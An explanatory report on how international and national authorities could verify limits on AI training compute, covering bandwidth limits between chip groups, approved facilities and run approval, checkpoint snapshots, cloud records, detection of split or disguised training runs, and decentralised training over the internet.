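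Memory limits the size of the model. Training needs much more memory than inference because the chips must also store the gradients and a record of earlier changes. Lucid Computing assumes eight bytes per weight for training and one for inference. The GB200 rack has 13.5 terabytes of fast memory, so it can run a model with six trillion weights but can train one with only about 1.7 trillion, or 3.8 trillion if it also uses its slower memory. To train a larger model, the owner would have to spread each copy over several racks, and data that normally stays on fast links would have to cross the slow ones.

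### How slow the outside links have to be

Scher and Thiergart calculated an example limit for groups of 128 H100s, the size Meta used for most of Llama 3.1 405B's pre-training. If the groups exchange gradients every 6.2 seconds, each has to send 131 gigabytes per second (GB/s) and receive the same amount. When a group processes users' prompts instead, it receives about 85 kilobytes per second (kB/s), roughly 1.5 million times less.

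The limit would have to be far below 131 GB/s, because some training methods need much less communication. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each group of chips trains alone for hundreds of steps before exchanging data. Other methods compress the data. Scher and Thiergart assumed that a violator could exchange data a hundred times less often and also compress it a hundredfold, which lowers the requirement to 13 megabytes per second (MB/s). To slow even this kind of training about a hundredfold, they arrived at a limit of 125 kB/s, or one megabit per second, which is only about one and a half times what inference needs. They offered the figure as an illustration, and some of their inputs were rough guesses.

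They also considered pipeline parallelism, in which each group holds some of the model's layers and passes intermediate results to the next group. Training this way needs at least a thousand times as much traffic as inference, a much smaller gap than when groups exchange gradients. In their example, 128 groups linked at 125 kB/s could process 12.5 tokens a second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression, compared with about 2.6 million tokens a second in Meta's training run.

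Such a tight limit also interferes with ordinary use. Loading Llama 3.1 405B into a group's memory at 125 kB/s would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would therefore allow full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest first sending a new model to a server the inspectors trust, which would check that the weights are allowed before sending them on.

The effect of a hundredfold slowdown depends on how many chips the owner has. A million H100s slowed a hundredfold would still do as much as 10,000 unrestricted ones, which is too few to reach 10^27 FLOP quickly but plenty for 10^24. The actual slowdown would probably be greater with so many groups, because beyond some point a model gains little from processing more text in each step. Still, the same link limit protects a run cap better when the owner has fewer chips, so a stock ceiling would directly strengthen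 a link limit by reducing the number of groups that could cooperate.

The effect of a limit also depends heavily on whether it applies to each chip or to a group. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the US Bureau of Industry and Security once asked for comments on restricting communication between chips to less than 1 GB/s outside an approved group. If a group of 128 H100s shared 1 GB/s, ordinary training of Llama 3.1 405B would take around 130 times as long, but low-communication training could continue at full speed. If each chip had its own 1 GB/s, the group would have 128 GB/s, almost exactly what ordinary training needs.

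### The 2026 test

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small prototype under the supervision of Aaron Scher of MIRI. It had two servers, each with two Nvidia A100s, connected by an ordinary Ethernet link that could carry 12.5 GB/s. Software on each server recorded the traffic and reported it every 15 seconds to a database, which raised an alarm when traffic exceeded a set level.

For the prohibited work, they trained two existing language models further on web text. These were Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion weights, and a smaller Mixtral model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. For the permitted work, they used other models to answer text requests and generate images and five-second videos.

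| Work | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, both models | 2 to 3 GB/s on average |
| Low-communication training (DiLoCo) | Mostly none, with bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s |
| Text inference | About 10 kB/s |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 kB/s |

Making videos produced less traffic than making images, because the chips spent longer on each video. This partly answers Scher and Thiergart's 2024 concern that a link limit might rule out making images and video. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 MB/s for their cluster. All the inference traffic stayed below that limit once the models had loaded. They also set an alarm for traffic above 2 GB in an hour.

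The limit would not suit every cluster. Image generation reached 700 kB/s with only one request every two seconds, so a service with twice as many requests would probably exceed 1 MB/s. Larger groups of chips also need more bandwidth. The authors estimate that 72 chips serving DeepSeek-R1 would exchange 1.4 MB/s, and they expect the inspector and the owner to negotiate a different limit where the owner can show that its inference needs one.

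One experiment imitated an owner trying to avoid detection by training Llama 3.1 8B with DiLoCo and letting the servers exchange data only once every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitoring still detected the run, because each exchange produced a burst far above the 1 MB/s threshold.

Unlike an alarm, a hard limit would seriously delay low-communication training of a model this small, though it would not make it impossible. At a steady 1 MB/s, the DiLoCo run's 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours to transfer, and the ordinary run's 10 terabytes would take nearly four months. At 2 GB/s, the ordinary run sends its 10 terabytes in less than an hour and a half of training. Larger models have more data to exchange, so a frontier model would be delayed much longer on the same link.

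The result also suggests that the link threshold in MIRI's draft treaty is loose. The threshold is 25 gigabits per second, or about 3 GB/s, which would allow the average traffic of the ordinary training runs in this test. The link between these two servers could carry 100 gigabits per second, four times the threshold, so the draft would have counted them as one cluster.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe their work as a starting point and list many weaknesses. Four chips poorly represent a production cluster, where inference often uses dozens of chips and may need more traffic between servers. They also did not test common inference techniques such as caching, in which the chips store intermediate results for reuse. If an operator moved those results between groups, permitted traffic would rise and the gap would narrow. Nor did they test scientific computing, which may legitimately need fast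 links.

The monitoring software ran on the operator's own servers, so the operator could easily have falsified its reports. It also covered only the main links and could miss bursts shorter than its 15-second interval, though the hourly total would reveal large transfers. The experiments included one simple form of low-communication training, and newer versions may need even less traffic. They did not include reinforcement learning or methods that train only a small fraction of a model's weights.

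### Moving the limit into separate hardware

Amodo Design, an engineering company, built a hardware version in 2026. It limits the bandwidth of each tray (a removable unit in a server rack) with a data processing unit (DPU), a programmable processor that handles network traffic separately from the server's main processor. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider the prototype a success and further evidence that link limits are practical. A limit enforced by a DPU under an inspector's control would be harder to fake than one enforced by software on the operator's servers, but someone would still have to check that no cable bypassed the DPU.

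Limiting the traffic on a network is simpler than recording it. Another Amodo project, described in *Network Traffic Hashing*, tried to create a digital fingerprint of all the data on a link. Links between racks in leading data centres commonly carry up to 800 gigabits per second. The project aimed for 400, but the DPU managed only about 162. A separate server with 32 processor cores could keep up when the data came in large packets, but a data centre would need one for every link. The fingerprints would, however, let inspectors check a repeated calculation against the original, which a bandwidth limit can't help them do.

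Lucid Computing has designed restricted inference pods for data centres that serve very large models. The company has a commercial interest in the idea, and when it wrote its brief it had not yet built the system or let anyone attack it. Each pod would be one rack of 72 GB200s, with enough memory to run a model of about six trillion weights. Its outside link would carry at most 125 MB/s in each direction, averaged over a minute. Users' requests would go to pods at random, so that one pod could not reliably send intermediate results to another. Any web search or program the model needed would run outside the pod. Inspectors would use cameras, enclosures and spot checks to make sure the racks had no other connections.

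Lucid's target is a model ten times as large as the pods are meant to serve. Training it would take about 480 terabytes of memory, as much as the fastest memory in 36 pods combined, so data would have to cross the limited links at every training step. The company estimates that this would make the run at least 350 times slower, and more likely 1,000 to 10,000 times. At roughly the lower bound, a run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy 720,000 chips for four years and cost $50 billion to $100 billion.

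An AI research tool wrote the appendix containing these calculations, which are best read as a rough argument for testing the design. They also depend on the layout. If the operator could choose which pods shared a router, the estimated slowdown could fall to about 25-fold. Lucid would prevent this by letting auditors assign the pods at random and reshuffle them regularly.

The design is much weaker for smaller models. Its limit of 125 MB/s is a thousand times the example limit by Scher and Thiergart, mainly because a modern rack handles more text and Lucid leaves room for images. It is also almost ten times the 13 MB/s at which they thought low-communication training of Llama 3.1 405B might be possible. A model of that size fits into one pod during training, so memory is no longer a barrier either. Lucid accepts that its limits don't address models that fit in a pod, and would leave these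 to a later system in which inspectors repeat samples of the work. Its pods could support a run cap of 10^27 FLOP on models larger than today's, but they would do little to enforce a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which a single pod could reach in six weeks.

### The A800 and H800

The United States has already tried a mild link limit through its export controls. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of chips that combined high processing power with links of 600 GB/s or more. Nvidia then made versions of its A100 and H100 chips for the Chinese market, called the A800 and H800. It reduced their links to 400 GB/s, from 600 GB/s on the A100 and 900 GB/s on the H100, but the Chinese versions were just as fast at the 16-bit calculations used in training.

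The slower links did not prevent frontier training. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis for R1, on 2,048 H800s and released it in December 2024. Its engineers had much of the communication happen while the chips were calculating, and limited how many servers processed each token. In October 2023, the United States had already stopped using link speed to decide which chips to restrict, and its new limits on processing power covered both the A800 and H800.

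A fixed set would restrict different links from the ones slowed in the H800, and much more severely. The H800 had slower links inside each server, but DeepSeek could still connect its servers with a normal data-centre network. A fixed set keeps the links within each group fast and slows the links between groups. The H800's 400 GB/s is 3,200 times the outside bandwidth of Lucid's pods and 400,000 times the 1 MB/s limit in the 2026 test.

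The size of the cut matters because chips can do some of their calculation while they exchange data. If communication takes up a tenth of a run, halving the link speed adds at most about a tenth to the total time, and careful scheduling can remove that delay. Under the limits Scher and Thiergart considered, communication would take up more than 99 per cent of the time, so the chips would be idle for most of the run and scheduling could recover very little.

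The DeepSeek case still gives some reason for caution. In a normal data centre, developers gain little by cutting communication far below what their links can carry. Under a tight link limit, each cut in communication would speed up the run almost in proportion, so a violator would have a strong reason to find new ways to communicate less. The methods published in 2024 or 2026 may therefore fall short of what a well-funded violator could achieve.

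### What a link limit can't prevent

Reinforcement learning is probably the largest gap in a link limit. Much of this training consists of inference, so separate groups of chips could work on the practice tasks and exchange mainly text, which looks like permitted traffic. They would still need updated weights from time to time, and strict control over loading new models would slow that down, though nobody has yet tested by how much. Scher and Thiergart saw a similar problem arising if developers came to use most of their training compute to generate data, since a link limit would barely slow that work.

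Training only a small fraction of a model's weights also produces less data to exchange, and such a run may fit inside one group of chips. A developer could then remove the model's safeguards or adapt it to a prohibited purpose without sending data over a limited link.

Inspectors also can't use a link limit to tell which model a group of chips is running. A group running a stolen model takes in and sends out text at a similar rate to one running an approved model. Inspectors can limit model size by making the groups smaller, since a model that doesn't fit runs very slowly, but two models of similar size would still look alike. To tell them apart, inspectors would need some access to the weights or the outputs.

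Hidden connections are another concern, though a limiter doesn't have to stop every leak. Scher and Thiergart thought that a concealed device with the speed of a 5G phone, about 500 megabits per second, could let a group join a distributed run, and they suggested metal enclosures to block radio signals. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that inspectors could tolerate leaks of a few kilobits per second, which are useless for ordinary training across groups. At five kilobits per second, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would take more than three years to transfer. Inspectors would therefore only need to find fast hidden links, which is easier than proving that no signal can escape.

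Link limits are also unsuitable for sites that train permitted models, because those sites need fast connections, as do some scientific simulations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no quantitative analysis of a limit that would stop frontier training and still allow such computing. An agreement that permits this work would have to let some facilities keep their fast links and use other means to check what the chips are doing.

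## How would approved facilities and advance approval of runs work?

The main proposal for data centres that keep their fast links is to monitor them and require an authority to approve each large training run before it starts. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 5×10^23 FLOP under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which bans training above twice that amount. The run would take about 15 days on 1,000 H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed.

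### Moving chips into monitored facilities

Before the developer could apply, its chips would have to be in a facility that inspectors know about. Once the treaty took effect, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, bring it into a declared facility and register it. The register would list the chips' locations, types, serial numbers and links, and the country would update it every 90 days. Owners would need to give 14 days' notice and get approval from the coalition's technical body before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had overseen their destruction, so an owner couldn't report chips as broken and keep using them.

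Scher and colleagues expect governments to locate the large sites within days or weeks. Moving the smaller clusters could take longer, because the receiving facilities may need more room. The 120-day deadline looks realistic only if existing sites have space to spare, since nobody can build a new data centre in that time.

Consolidation would also make it easier for other countries to disable the chips if their owner's government broke the agreement. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, but a government that fears an attack on its data centres would have a reason to spread them out.

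*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggests that governments could also license the companies that operate large data centres, much as they license operators of critical infrastructure. An operator that filed false reports could lose its licence or its access to the newest chips.

### The application

The developer would file its training code, all its training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors can check the estimate using a common rule of thumb for language models, which is six operations per weight for every token of training text. By that rule, a model with 20 billion weights trained on about four trillion tokens needs roughly 5×10^23 FLOP.

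The technical body's staff would read the code and data under supervision, and a log would record what they opened. If the developer withheld data, the staff could reject the run for that reason alone. Inspectors would also compare the code with a list of permitted training methods. Because the treaty restricts research into better methods, an unfamiliar method could be a sign of forbidden research. Finally, American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would both have to approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse or demand changes.

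A commercial developer would give up a lot of secrecy in this process. Inspectors are not allowed to take data or storage devices out of the building, but they can remember what they read. The technical body would also share information about declared runs with both governments.

### Monitoring during the run

Once the run starts, inspectors could watch it with cameras and with measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Scher and colleagues point to precedents in nuclear power. The American regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras around the world. Cameras can show whether anybody adds chips or cables, but they can't identify the model in training. The technical body could therefore ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model, and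 order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

The snapshots that Shavit proposed in 2023 would help connect the chips' activity with the application. At random moments, the firmware briefly freezes a chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The owner stores the copy, and the chip keeps only a hash, a short string calculated from the copy. Altering even one number in the copy would almost certainly change its hash, so an inspector can later ask for the copy and check it against the hash on the chip. Shavit suggests an average of one snapshot per chip every ten days, so 1,000 chips would produce about 100 a day.

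### Re-running parts of the training

An inspector can't interpret a snapshot on its own, so the developer keeps a training transcript with the settings, the training data in order and a series of checkpoints. The inspector chooses two neighbouring checkpoints, loads the earlier one, repeats the training steps between them and compares the result with the later one. The result should be close to the later checkpoint but needn't be identical, since small hardware differences add up.

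If the developer in the example saved a checkpoint every hour, the transcript would have about 350 segments. Re-running 20 of them would take about 6 per cent of the original compute. If a tenth of the segments were false, a random sample of 20 would include at least one false one nearly nine times out of ten. If only one were false, the sample would have about a 6 per cent chance of including it. Random checks would therefore probably expose a largely invented transcript but miss a single altered segment.

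Inspectors can improve on this by also choosing segments that look unusual. Shavit notes that inspectors could keep their methods secret, so a developer would have to commit to a transcript without knowing how it would be tested. He also suggests recording a hash of the settings and data before training begins, which would prevent the developer from inventing them afterwards. But other researchers have produced false transcripts that passed an early version of the re-running test, and Shavit treats a reliable version as an unsolved problem. Reinforcement learning makes the problem harder, because much of the training data doesn't exist until the model produces it, so the developer can't commit to it in advance.

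Inspectors can also use snapshots to find undeclared runs. If a fraction f of all chips holds a snapshot from such a run, the chance that none of n randomly chosen chips holds one is (1 − f)^n. Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would need to check for a 90 per cent chance of catching a month-long run. The table applies his method to the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026, treating each as one chip running at full 16-bit speed.

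| Run cap | Chips needed for a one-month run | Chips to inspect each month |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | About 390 | About 94,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | About 390,000 | About 93 |

Shavit estimates that one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, enforcing the lower cap would take more than 1,100 inspectors, about four times as many as the IAEA had in 2021, while enforcing the higher one would take one or two. The guarantee applies only to runs that reach twice the cap, because snapshots taken before a run reaches the cap aren't evidence of a violation. To catch smaller violations, inspectors would have to check more chips.

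### A jointly verified data centre

Re-running needs a computer that both sides trust. The developer has to be sure that nobody there will steal the model, and the inspector has to be sure that the results are genuine. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose that states build and guard a neutral data centre together. It would work as follows:

1. During training, equipment at the developer's site produces cryptographic commitments. Like Shavit's hashes, these fix what the code, data and weights were without revealing them.
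2. The developer sends the actual files to the neutral data centre in encrypted form, and software there checks that they match the commitments.
3. The inspecting state sends its own tests, which the developer can't see.
4. The centre runs the tests and releases only the results.

The commitments could come from confidential computing, a feature of some current AI chips that keeps data encrypted and produces proof of what the chip ran. They could also come from devices that record all network traffic. Harack and colleagues would like to use both, since a flaw in one would probably not affect the other. They think some equipment outside the chips could be ready within months, although Amodo Design's attempt to fingerprint network traffic reached less than half its target speed.

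Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't yet verify compliance with rules about computation in data centres, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart were less hopeful in 2024 and called mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Nobody can examine every circuit in an advanced chip without destroying it, so each side would have to accept some hardware it can't fully check. The secret tests create a similar problem because they could contain code meant to extract the model. Harack and colleagues suggest developing ways to prove that a private test does only what its author claims.

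Until such a centre exists, Scher and Thiergart would give inspectors more physical access to make up for the missing technology. This could begin sooner, but developers and governments would have to reveal more.

### Approval through cloud companies

Many developers rent their chips, so a cloud company could do much of the checking. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that a government controls where an exported chip first goes but has no direct control over its resale. A cloud company can restrict who uses its chips for as long as it owns them.

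Under the scheme Heim and colleagues propose, the company would first identify the customer and whoever ultimately owns it, as banks do. The customer would declare what it planned to run. Before renting out enough chips for a run above the legal threshold, the company would ask for proof that the developer had notified the government or received its approval. It would then compare the customer's declaration with its own records, and could pause the run if it exceeded the approved total. To protect privacy, it might report to the government only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

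Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud companies and studied others' privacy policies to find out what such companies can see:

- Billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long. They are very hard to falsify.
- Companies already measure power use and network traffic to keep their equipment working.
- Some also record how busy each chip is.
- They normally can't inspect a customer's code, training data or model.

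In the example, billing records would show only that 1,000 H100s were in use for 15 days, which is enough for about 1.2×10^24 FLOP at the rated 16-bit speed. That is above the ban's threshold, although the run used 5×10^23. The cloud company could clear the developer only if it also knew how busy the chips were. It would also need to tell training from other work, which is harder when a customer tries to disguise the training.

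A cloud company can therefore help enforce a limit on the size of a run, but it can't check whether the developer used only permitted methods. Forcing it to look inside customers' work could be illegal in some countries. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) warns that American rules requiring access to encrypted user data, or the ability to decrypt it, would raise serious concerns under the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and limit government searches. Confidential computing may eventually let customers prove facts about their training without exposing the data.

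### Who decides, and what follows a refusal

Heim and colleagues mainly describe companies carrying out government rules. But a cloud company could also set its own conditions in its terms of service, so there are three versions of approval.

| | International treaty | National regulator | Cloud company's own terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | American and Chinese inspectors, each with a veto | The regulator, while cloud companies check for its approval | The company |
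| What the overseer sees | Code, data and checkpoints | The developer's filing and some usage records | Usage records |
| After a refusal | The run is illegal in every member country | The developer can appeal or try another country | The developer can try another company |
| If a run exceeds its estimate | It must stop at the treaty's ban, but the draft has no rule for smaller overruns | The cloud company can pause it at the approved total | The company can limit or end its service |

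The last row matters because a large site could go from its approved limit to the ban threshold within hours. If the 1,000 chips in the example kept training after the approved 5×10^23 FLOP, they would reach the threshold in 15 days, which should give inspectors time to notice. A site with 100,000 chips would reach it in three and a half hours. Approval should therefore specify the number of chips as well as the FLOP, and large sites need an automatic stop.

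National approval is weaker if developers can move abroad. Heim and colleagues suggest an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The United States and its allies could also sell advanced chips only to countries that adopted the rules. This would work only if they kept their lead in chips, and it could hurt the American chip industry.

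### Companies and governments that check themselves

Approval through cloud companies works best when the cloud company and the developer have different interests. Google, however, builds data centres for its own models, and in 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic had close financial ties to the companies that supplied their computing. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to internal use, so that a company couldn't avoid them by claiming to have no customer. They acknowledge that a company and its partner would have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports. To counter this, they propose outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers and rules that keep cloud companies independent of their customers. Government inspectors are probably the only convincing check on the largest developers, with the cloud company's records useful mainly as a second source.

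State-run facilities are even harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visits at military and intelligence sites, though they admit that other countries might consider this unfair. It would also mean lighter inspections for the owners with the most resources to cheat. Harack and colleagues recommend research into data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could check before a military moved them to a secret location. Nobody has yet shown how to continue monitoring them there, as would be necessary.

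A cloud company can't realistically police its own government, and foreign customers may not trust it to resist that government. Heim and colleagues mention China's 2017 intelligence law, which obliges companies to assist state intelligence work, and American orders in 2022 that gave the government access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. Among other things, they suggest that cloud companies report a customer from an allied country to that country's government, which could then share some of the information with the United States.

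### Changes after approval

Developers often adjust a training run after it has started, for instance when the model stops improving. Under the draft treaty, the technical body would approve a set of small changes in advance, and the developer would report any it made. Requiring a new review for every larger change could leave 1,000 expensive chips idle while the developer waited. But if the list of permitted changes were too broad, the final run might have little in common with the one the inspectors approved.

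Shavit's snapshots and hashes would show whether the developer had kept to its filing, but usually only after the fact. Further training of the finished model would need separate approval if it took more than 10^22 FLOP.

### A slow or biased authority

The treaty's approval threshold is low enough to create a lot of work. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^22 FLOP would cost only about $10,000, so American and Chinese inspectors would have to visit a facility to approve runs that many university groups could afford. A licence threshold of 10^25 FLOP would apply to far fewer runs. The draft's exceptions for uses such as medicine could include a presumption of approval, but that would not help general-purpose developers.

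Their draft sets no deadline for deciding whether to approve a run. Another version of the treaty counts 30 days of silence as approval, but lets the authority extend that period as often as it likes. Even without an extension, a decision could take twice as long as the 15-day run in the example.

Each side could also use its veto to hold back the other's companies. Fear of retaliation might deter this, and a government could take its complaint to the treaty's dispute process. A deadlock that blocks harmless runs is tolerable to people who want to halt AI development, but it would give a government that wants its AI industry to grow a reason not to sign.

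A national regulator is more likely to make the opposite mistake and approve too many runs. Heim and colleagues would put theirs in the US Commerce Department, so that one body weighs AI's risks together with its benefits to industry. But the department also promotes American business, so it would face pressure to approve American companies' runs. The treaty protects better against this bias because two rival governments must approve each run.

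## Can overseers recognise one large run divided into smaller parts?

An authority that approves training runs one at a time gives developers a reason to make a large run look like several small ones. Banks face a similar problem. American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers split a large deposit into smaller ones to avoid the report, a practice known as structuring. The equivalent in AI, compute structuring, is dividing or relabelling computing work so that each part stays below a regulatory threshold.

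Banks add up a customer's deposits to look for structuring (splitting a large sum to avoid reporting rules), and an overseer could add up computing jobs in the same way. It would be harder to know which jobs to count, because a block of chip time might be used for training, inference or a weather forecast, whereas a deposit is obviously money. But the splitting should be easier to detect because the parts of a training run, unlike separate deposits, have to share their results, which leaves traces and usually wastes some computation.

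### Adding up related jobs

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a method that relies on cloud companies' records. The method extends the scheme that Fist co-wrote with Heim and colleagues.

In the first step, each cloud company compares every job with three thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of links between servers. A job counts as training if it reaches all three or the customer declares it as training, and as possible training if it reaches only one or two. The company ignores jobs below all three. The threshold for total operations has to be far below the legal one because the overseer is looking for fragments. Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24 for a legal threshold of 10^26.

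In the second step, the overseer collects a customer's flagged jobs from all the cloud companies and adds up those that ran one after another. Jobs that ran at the same time count together only if they exchanged more than a set amount of data. The overseer then combines the two groups. An inspector examines the jobs more closely if the total exceeds the legal threshold, or if their combined speed is high enough to complete a frontier run within three or four years.

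Suppose that runs above 10^26 FLOP need approval, and that the overseer flags any job that reaches a total of 10^24 FLOP, a speed of 10^18 FLOP/s, or 50 GB/s between servers. These numbers are invented. One customer runs four jobs with three cloud companies, and the first three jobs use fast links.

| Job | Cloud company | Period | Total FLOP | Average FLOP/s | Result of first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
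| 1 | A | January to March | 4×10^25 | 5×10^18 | Training |
| 2 | B | April to June | 3.5×10^25 | 4.5×10^18 | Training |
| 3 | C | April to June | 3.5×10^25 | 4.5×10^18 | Training |
| 4 | A | One week in May | 10^22 | 1.7×10^16 | Ignored |

No single job reaches half the legal threshold. But jobs 2 and 3 exchanged 50 terabytes while they ran, which is over the overseer's limit of 10 terabytes, so they count together as 7×10^25 FLOP. Job 1, which ended just before they started, brings the total to 1.1×10^26 FLOP, so the customer needed approval.

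An inspector would probably have visited much earlier, since job 1 alone ran at five times the speed threshold. But the threshold would also cause false alarms, because 10^18 FLOP/s is the speed of only about 1,000 H100s, and any company with a popular chatbot uses far more. Seferis and Fist accept these false alarms because so few companies can afford frontier training that the extra inspections would cost little.

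This is reasonable for a high run cap but not for a low one. With MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, the same three-year rule would set the speed threshold at about 11 H100s. The first step would flag jobs of 10^22 FLOP, and overseers would have to investigate much ordinary academic research.

### What the method assumes

Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training, and that these companies measure their customers' jobs, know who the customers are, and share reports on large jobs with each other or with a central body. They also assume that a developer wants its new model within about 18 months.

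Sharing reports is the hardest condition to meet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) expects that overseers would struggle to detect parallel structuring without shared reports. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes auditing the total computation each restricted customer has bought, and concludes that cloud companies would need a platform for sharing information. The American rule of November 2026 doesn't produce these customer totals. Seferis and Fist consider the obstacle to sharing political, since the United States, the EU and China would all have to take part.

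Their method also starts from the customer's identity. If the overseer doesn't know that two accounts belong to the same owner, it may never add their jobs together. Checks on who ultimately owns a customer are therefore as important as the technical measurements.

The 18-month limit is less of a problem than it looks. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates how long a developer could train before newer chips and methods overtook the run, using a formula from Epoch AI:

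longest sensible run = 1 ÷ (growth in chip performance per dollar + growth in efficiency of methods + growth in spending)

The growth rates are yearly and logarithmic. At recent rates, the longest worthwhile training run lasts about four and a half months. Rahman calculates that a treaty slowing all three growth rates would extend this to 740 days, which is longer than 18 months. But Seferis and Fist set their speed threshold for runs of three to four years, so it would still flag a developer who took two years.

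Seferis and Fist conceded that their method would fail if the parts of a run could train while exchanging little or no data, because the overseer would then have no reason to add the parallel jobs together. They thought this unlikely at frontier scale, because the experiments they reviewed had cut communication 500-fold only in models of at most a billion weights, and a frontier model would still exchange enough data at regular intervals to stand out. They argued for the method but did not test it on real cloud records, so its error rate is unknown.

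### Telling training from other work

A customer might also disguise training as something else. Seferis and Fist argue that the customer can run extra work alongside the training but can't remove the operations that training needs, so a job above the thresholds stays above them. The job will therefore be flagged, but the inspector still has to work out which of the many flagged jobs are really training.

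Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a chip's routine measurements could reveal AI training. Nvidia's chips already report nine quantities that reveal nothing about the customer's data or model, including power draw, temperature and memory use. The researchers recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, and the researchers had disguised 421 of them. The non-training runs were inference or other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

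The researchers used the recordings to build a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort work into categories. It was 98.2 per cent accurate overall, detecting 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagging 3.06 per cent of other work as training. It was more than 99 per cent accurate on undisguised work run on GPU models missing from its examples.

A false-alarm rate of 3 per cent would produce many false alarms in a large data centre. If 10,000 permitted jobs and ten hidden training jobs ran there, the classifier would raise about 316 alarms, of which only ten would be real. An overseer could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but would then miss more hidden training. The classifier is accurate enough to help choose where to inspect, but not to prove a violation.

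In each of five rounds of tests, the researchers disguised training in new ways and then retrained the classifier on those disguises. A classifier that had seen only honest work missed some disguises almost every time. After retraining, it recognised every disguise it had seen. Its detection rate for unseen disguises averaged 95.2 per cent when the evader didn't know how the classifier worked. In the last round, the evader could study the previous classifier in detail, and detection of unseen disguises fell to between 43 and 87 per cent. Overseers would therefore have good reason to keep their classifier secret and update it often.

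Training spread over several GPUs was much easier to detect, at 99.6 to 100 per cent, because the traffic between chips provided more evidence. That is encouraging for a run cap, since large runs need many chips. But the largest test used eight GPUs, and a data centre with thousands might run a more confusing mixture of work.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that physics helps the overseer, because processing a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation in training as in inference, and so more energy. But a meter measures how much energy a chip used, not how much text it processed, and a chip that handles three times as much text in inference might use about the same energy. The experiments are better evidence than this argument.

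The classifier also depends on honest measurements. When a customer rents chips, the cloud company controls the servers and can collect the measurements, but an owner who runs the data centre could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari say the chips would then need a protected way to read the measurements, signed transmission to the overseer, and a guarantee that nobody had replaced the monitoring software.

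Inspectors could avoid trusting the chip by attaching their own sensors. In Gargiulo and Kulp's single-chip tests, one update to a model's weights could remain visible in the power draw even when inference surrounded it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a detector that is given no examples of training or disguises. The detector compares a chip's electrical current with separate recordings of the work the operator declared. This approach could help against new disguises, because the overseer needs to know only what the permitted work looks like. The bandwidth limits that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested do not require overseers to classify workloads.

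Workload classification can show that two groups of chips are both training, but not that they are training the same model. An overseer would have to establish that link from the data the groups exchange, from common ownership, or from snapshots of the weights like those Shavit proposed.

### Models trained over the internet

Low-communication training makes it harder for overseers to link the parts of a run. It also lets people train together over ordinary internet connections, so that no cloud company can see the whole run. Several groups do this openly, so their results show what is possible.

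*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the largest such run by total compute. Participants could join and leave freely, and each contributed eight Nvidia B200s. They exchanged updates rarely and compressed them more than 146-fold. *Agora* (2026), from the company Pluralis Research, describes a smaller model that 330 contributors trained in 40 days, mostly on consumer GPUs. The run was 63 per cent as efficient as a comparable one on H100s in one place.

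In *Orion-100B*, Cruz reports a run with more weights than either, on 48 GPUs in five American data centres. The run stopped after about two days because of the cost, so it demonstrated the system but did not produce a finished model.

| Model | Weights | Training text | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8×10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | 2.6×10^22 |
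| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion tokens | 6.6×10^20 |

The estimates assume six operations per weight for each token. Covenant-72B used well over the amount of compute at which MIRI's draft would require approval, and about half the amount at which it would ban a run. Its compute was a twentieth of the EU's threshold and less than 1 per cent of California's. Training over the internet therefore already matters for a very low run cap, but it is still far from reaching a high one.

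Another project shows how hard it can be to define one run. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a 70-day public competition in which anyone could take the current best model, train it further and submit the result. The best model changed 203 times. Competitors chose their own data and hardware, and the published description doesn't give the total compute they used. The final model averaged 62 per cent on 11 tests, against 58 per cent for Covenant-72B, which has eight times as many weights. A regulator who wanted the total FLOP would have had to collect records from every winner in the chain, even though nobody was hiding anything.

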